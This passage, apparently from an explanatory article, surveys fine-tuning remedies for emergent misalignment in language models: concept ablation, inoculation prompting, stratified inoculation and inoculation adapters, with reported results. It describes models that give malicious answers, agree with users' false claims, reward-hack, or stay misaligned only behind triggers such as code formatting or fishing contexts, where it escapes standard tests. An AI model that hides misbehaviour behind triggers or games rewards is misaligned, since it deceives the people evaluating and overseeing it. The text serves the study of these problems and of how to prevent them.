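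During fine-tuning, the program removes each chosen direction by projection. For a direction u of length 1, the activation h becomes

h′ = h − (h · u) u.

For example, removing the direction (0, 1) from the activation (3, 4) leaves (3, 0). The developer switches the projection off after training. In the toy model with the features g and c, removing g during training leaves only c to learn from, so the weights become (0, 5). When g returns, its weight is still 0 and unrelated requests are unaffected.

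*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* reports that the method, using directions from principal component analysis, reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code roughly tenfold in a Qwen2.5 coding model with 32 billion weights. The reduction was about sixfold in Mistral-Small, which has 24 billion weights.

The method does not need counterexamples, which is useful when people can't recognise the unwanted behaviour well enough to write or select them. But the developer still has to find a direction for the unwanted concept and needs some way to observe the behaviour to check that the method worked.

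A deep network can also learn a behavior through directions that a constraint leaves free, just as a classifier can recover an erased feature from the remaining ones. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tested a related method that discourages training from strengthening a fixed set of internal features. It reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six kinds of training data, without hurting performance on the target task. But the misalignment returned under prolonged fine-tuning, apparently through other features or layers.

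### Changing the context of the examples

Inoculation prompting is a third kind of remedy, because it changes the context in which the model sees existing examples without changing the model class or the answers in the dataset. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples, asking for the unwanted behaviour, and leaves it out when the model is in use.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When each training example also included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish without capitals.

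Their explanation is that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training does less to make it part of the model's general behaviour. Suppose the model would start an answer in Spanish with a probability of 1% without the instruction and 95% with it. With the usual loss, −log p, training pushes up the score for that choice in proportion to 1 − p, so the push is about a twentieth as strong with the instruction (0.05) as without it (0.99). The push towards capitals stays the same, because the instruction doesn't mention them.

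The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment in three settings, and the models still learned their narrow tasks. In one setting, the misalignment came from harmless answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. A similar instruction that described writing code but did not mention any flaw did not have this effect.

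Results elsewhere vary. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong instruction reduced misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion weights. In the comparison by Kaczér and colleagues, average misalignment fell only from 18.8% to 11.5% in the smaller Qwen2.5 model, but from 30.3% to 4.5% in the larger one, where the instruction also weakened the narrow behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues, as cited in *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), reported that inoculation prompting reduced misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75–90% in production reinforcement learning.

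Suppressing an unwanted behavior also doesn't teach a model the right answer. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested inoculation prompting on models that agree with users' false claims. The method rarely produced a model that both rejected the false claim and gave the correct answer.

### Misalignment behind a trigger

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that several remedies can hide emergent misalignment from standard tests. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of fish recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient and harmless recipes without fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual general questions. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question about making quick money mentioned the maritime industry, and 8.7% were misaligned when a question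 about being bored on a road trip was changed to be about a fishing trip.

They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, which is close to what Kaczér and colleagues did. These are the shares of misaligned answers to general questions:

| Share of insecure code | Model | Standard questions | With an instruction to format the answer as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
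| 20% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The toy model can reproduce this with one more feature, f, which is 1 for anything formatted as code. Ordinary conversations force w_g to be 0, but many combinations of w_c and w_f still fit the coding examples. The smallest weights that fit are about 0.19 for c and 0.96 for f. These weights leave ordinary conversations unchanged but produce 96% of the harmful change on a general question formatted as code. The added data ruled out the broad lesson but left a third one possible, to be malicious whenever the request looks like the training data.

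A counterexample to this lesson would be a harmless answer to a general question in code format. The developer has to think of the trigger before adding such an example, and a dataset may contain many possible triggers. Adding more ordinary conversations is less useful. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations, and the models still gave misaligned answers to code-related prompts.

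Kaczér and colleagues did not search for triggers, so some of the 94.3% reduction may hold only for questions unlike the training data. Dubiński and colleagues found that the remedies often reduced misbehaviour even when a trigger was present, so the remedies still have some value.

Inoculation creates its own triggers, because the training data link the unwanted behaviour to a particular instruction. That instruction can bring the behaviour back, and so can harmless instructions with a similar form, even ones with the opposite meaning. Dubiński and colleagues found that the problem was smaller when the model wrote its own training answers or the examples included written-out reasoning, but it did not disappear.

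The wanted behaviour can also become tied to the instruction. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, examined seven setups and found that a fixed instruction can stop any learned trait from appearing once the instruction is removed. Part of the apparent success of inoculation may therefore come from testing the model in a different context from the one it was trained in. In their experiments, varying the instruction's wording sometimes recovered the wanted trait, but often made inoculation much worse at suppressing the unwanted one.

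### Specifying when each trait should appear

If every example carries the same inoculation instruction, the data never show what the model should do without it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap with stratified inoculation prompting. This method takes a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one, and repeats them in training under many prompts, including ones that negate the instruction. All other examples keep the instruction.

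They tested this in six setups, each with a different pair of traits, such as answering in French and writing in capitals. The clean examples made up 5% of the dataset, and repeating them raised their share of training to 25%. Compared with models trained with ordinary inoculation, the resulting models showed the unwanted trait less often under prompts that did not ask for it, and retained the wanted trait better. The improvement also extended to kinds of prompts absent from training.

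Repetition alone does not explain the stratified version's advantage over ordinary inoculation. In one control, the clean examples appeared just as often, but every example carried the inoculation instruction. This control did better than ordinary inoculation but worse than the stratified version. The control and the stratified version used the same examples at the same frequencies, so the remaining difference came from the prompts.

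Mistakenly putting examples with the unwanted trait in the clean set increased leakage substantially, because those examples directly teach the model to show the trait without the instruction. Leaving clean examples among the inoculated ones did little harm, so inoculating is the safer choice when a developer is unsure about an example. The model can still produce the unwanted trait on request, and its average leakage remained above that of a model trained entirely on clean data.

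Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with an inoculation adapter, a small set of extra weights that they first train to produce the unwanted trait. They freeze this adapter and attach it to the model while they train a second adapter on the task, then discard the first. The training data contains no instruction, so the model can't learn to show the unwanted trait in response to one.

The adapter also works for traits that no instruction can bring out. In one setup, the training answers were in French encoded with a cipher the model did not know, and the aim was to teach the model to answer in French without the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed because the model could not use the cipher on request. With the adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though none of its training answers were in plain French.

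Riché and colleagues compared the adapters with inoculation prompting, preventive steering, concept ablation and a KL penalty in nine setups. Their tests are harder than those of Kaczér and colleagues in one respect, because the wanted trait also had to spread to unrelated questions. A method that limits all such spread can prevent broad misalignment, but it fails these tests. The KL penalty, which they applied to neutral data, was the weakest of the four older methods on average. Concept ablation also kept less of the wanted trait than the best alternatives, relative to how much of the unwanted trait it removed.

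The basic adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly and showed no new triggers in three setups where inoculation prompting had created them. An automated search for harmful prompts also found none. But the basic adapter kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting or preventive steering did. Two variants that adjust the adapter's strength kept more of the wanted trait, but they suppressed the unwanted trait less and showed some new triggers. The averages have wide confidence intervals, so it is unclear how much better the adapters are than the best older methods.
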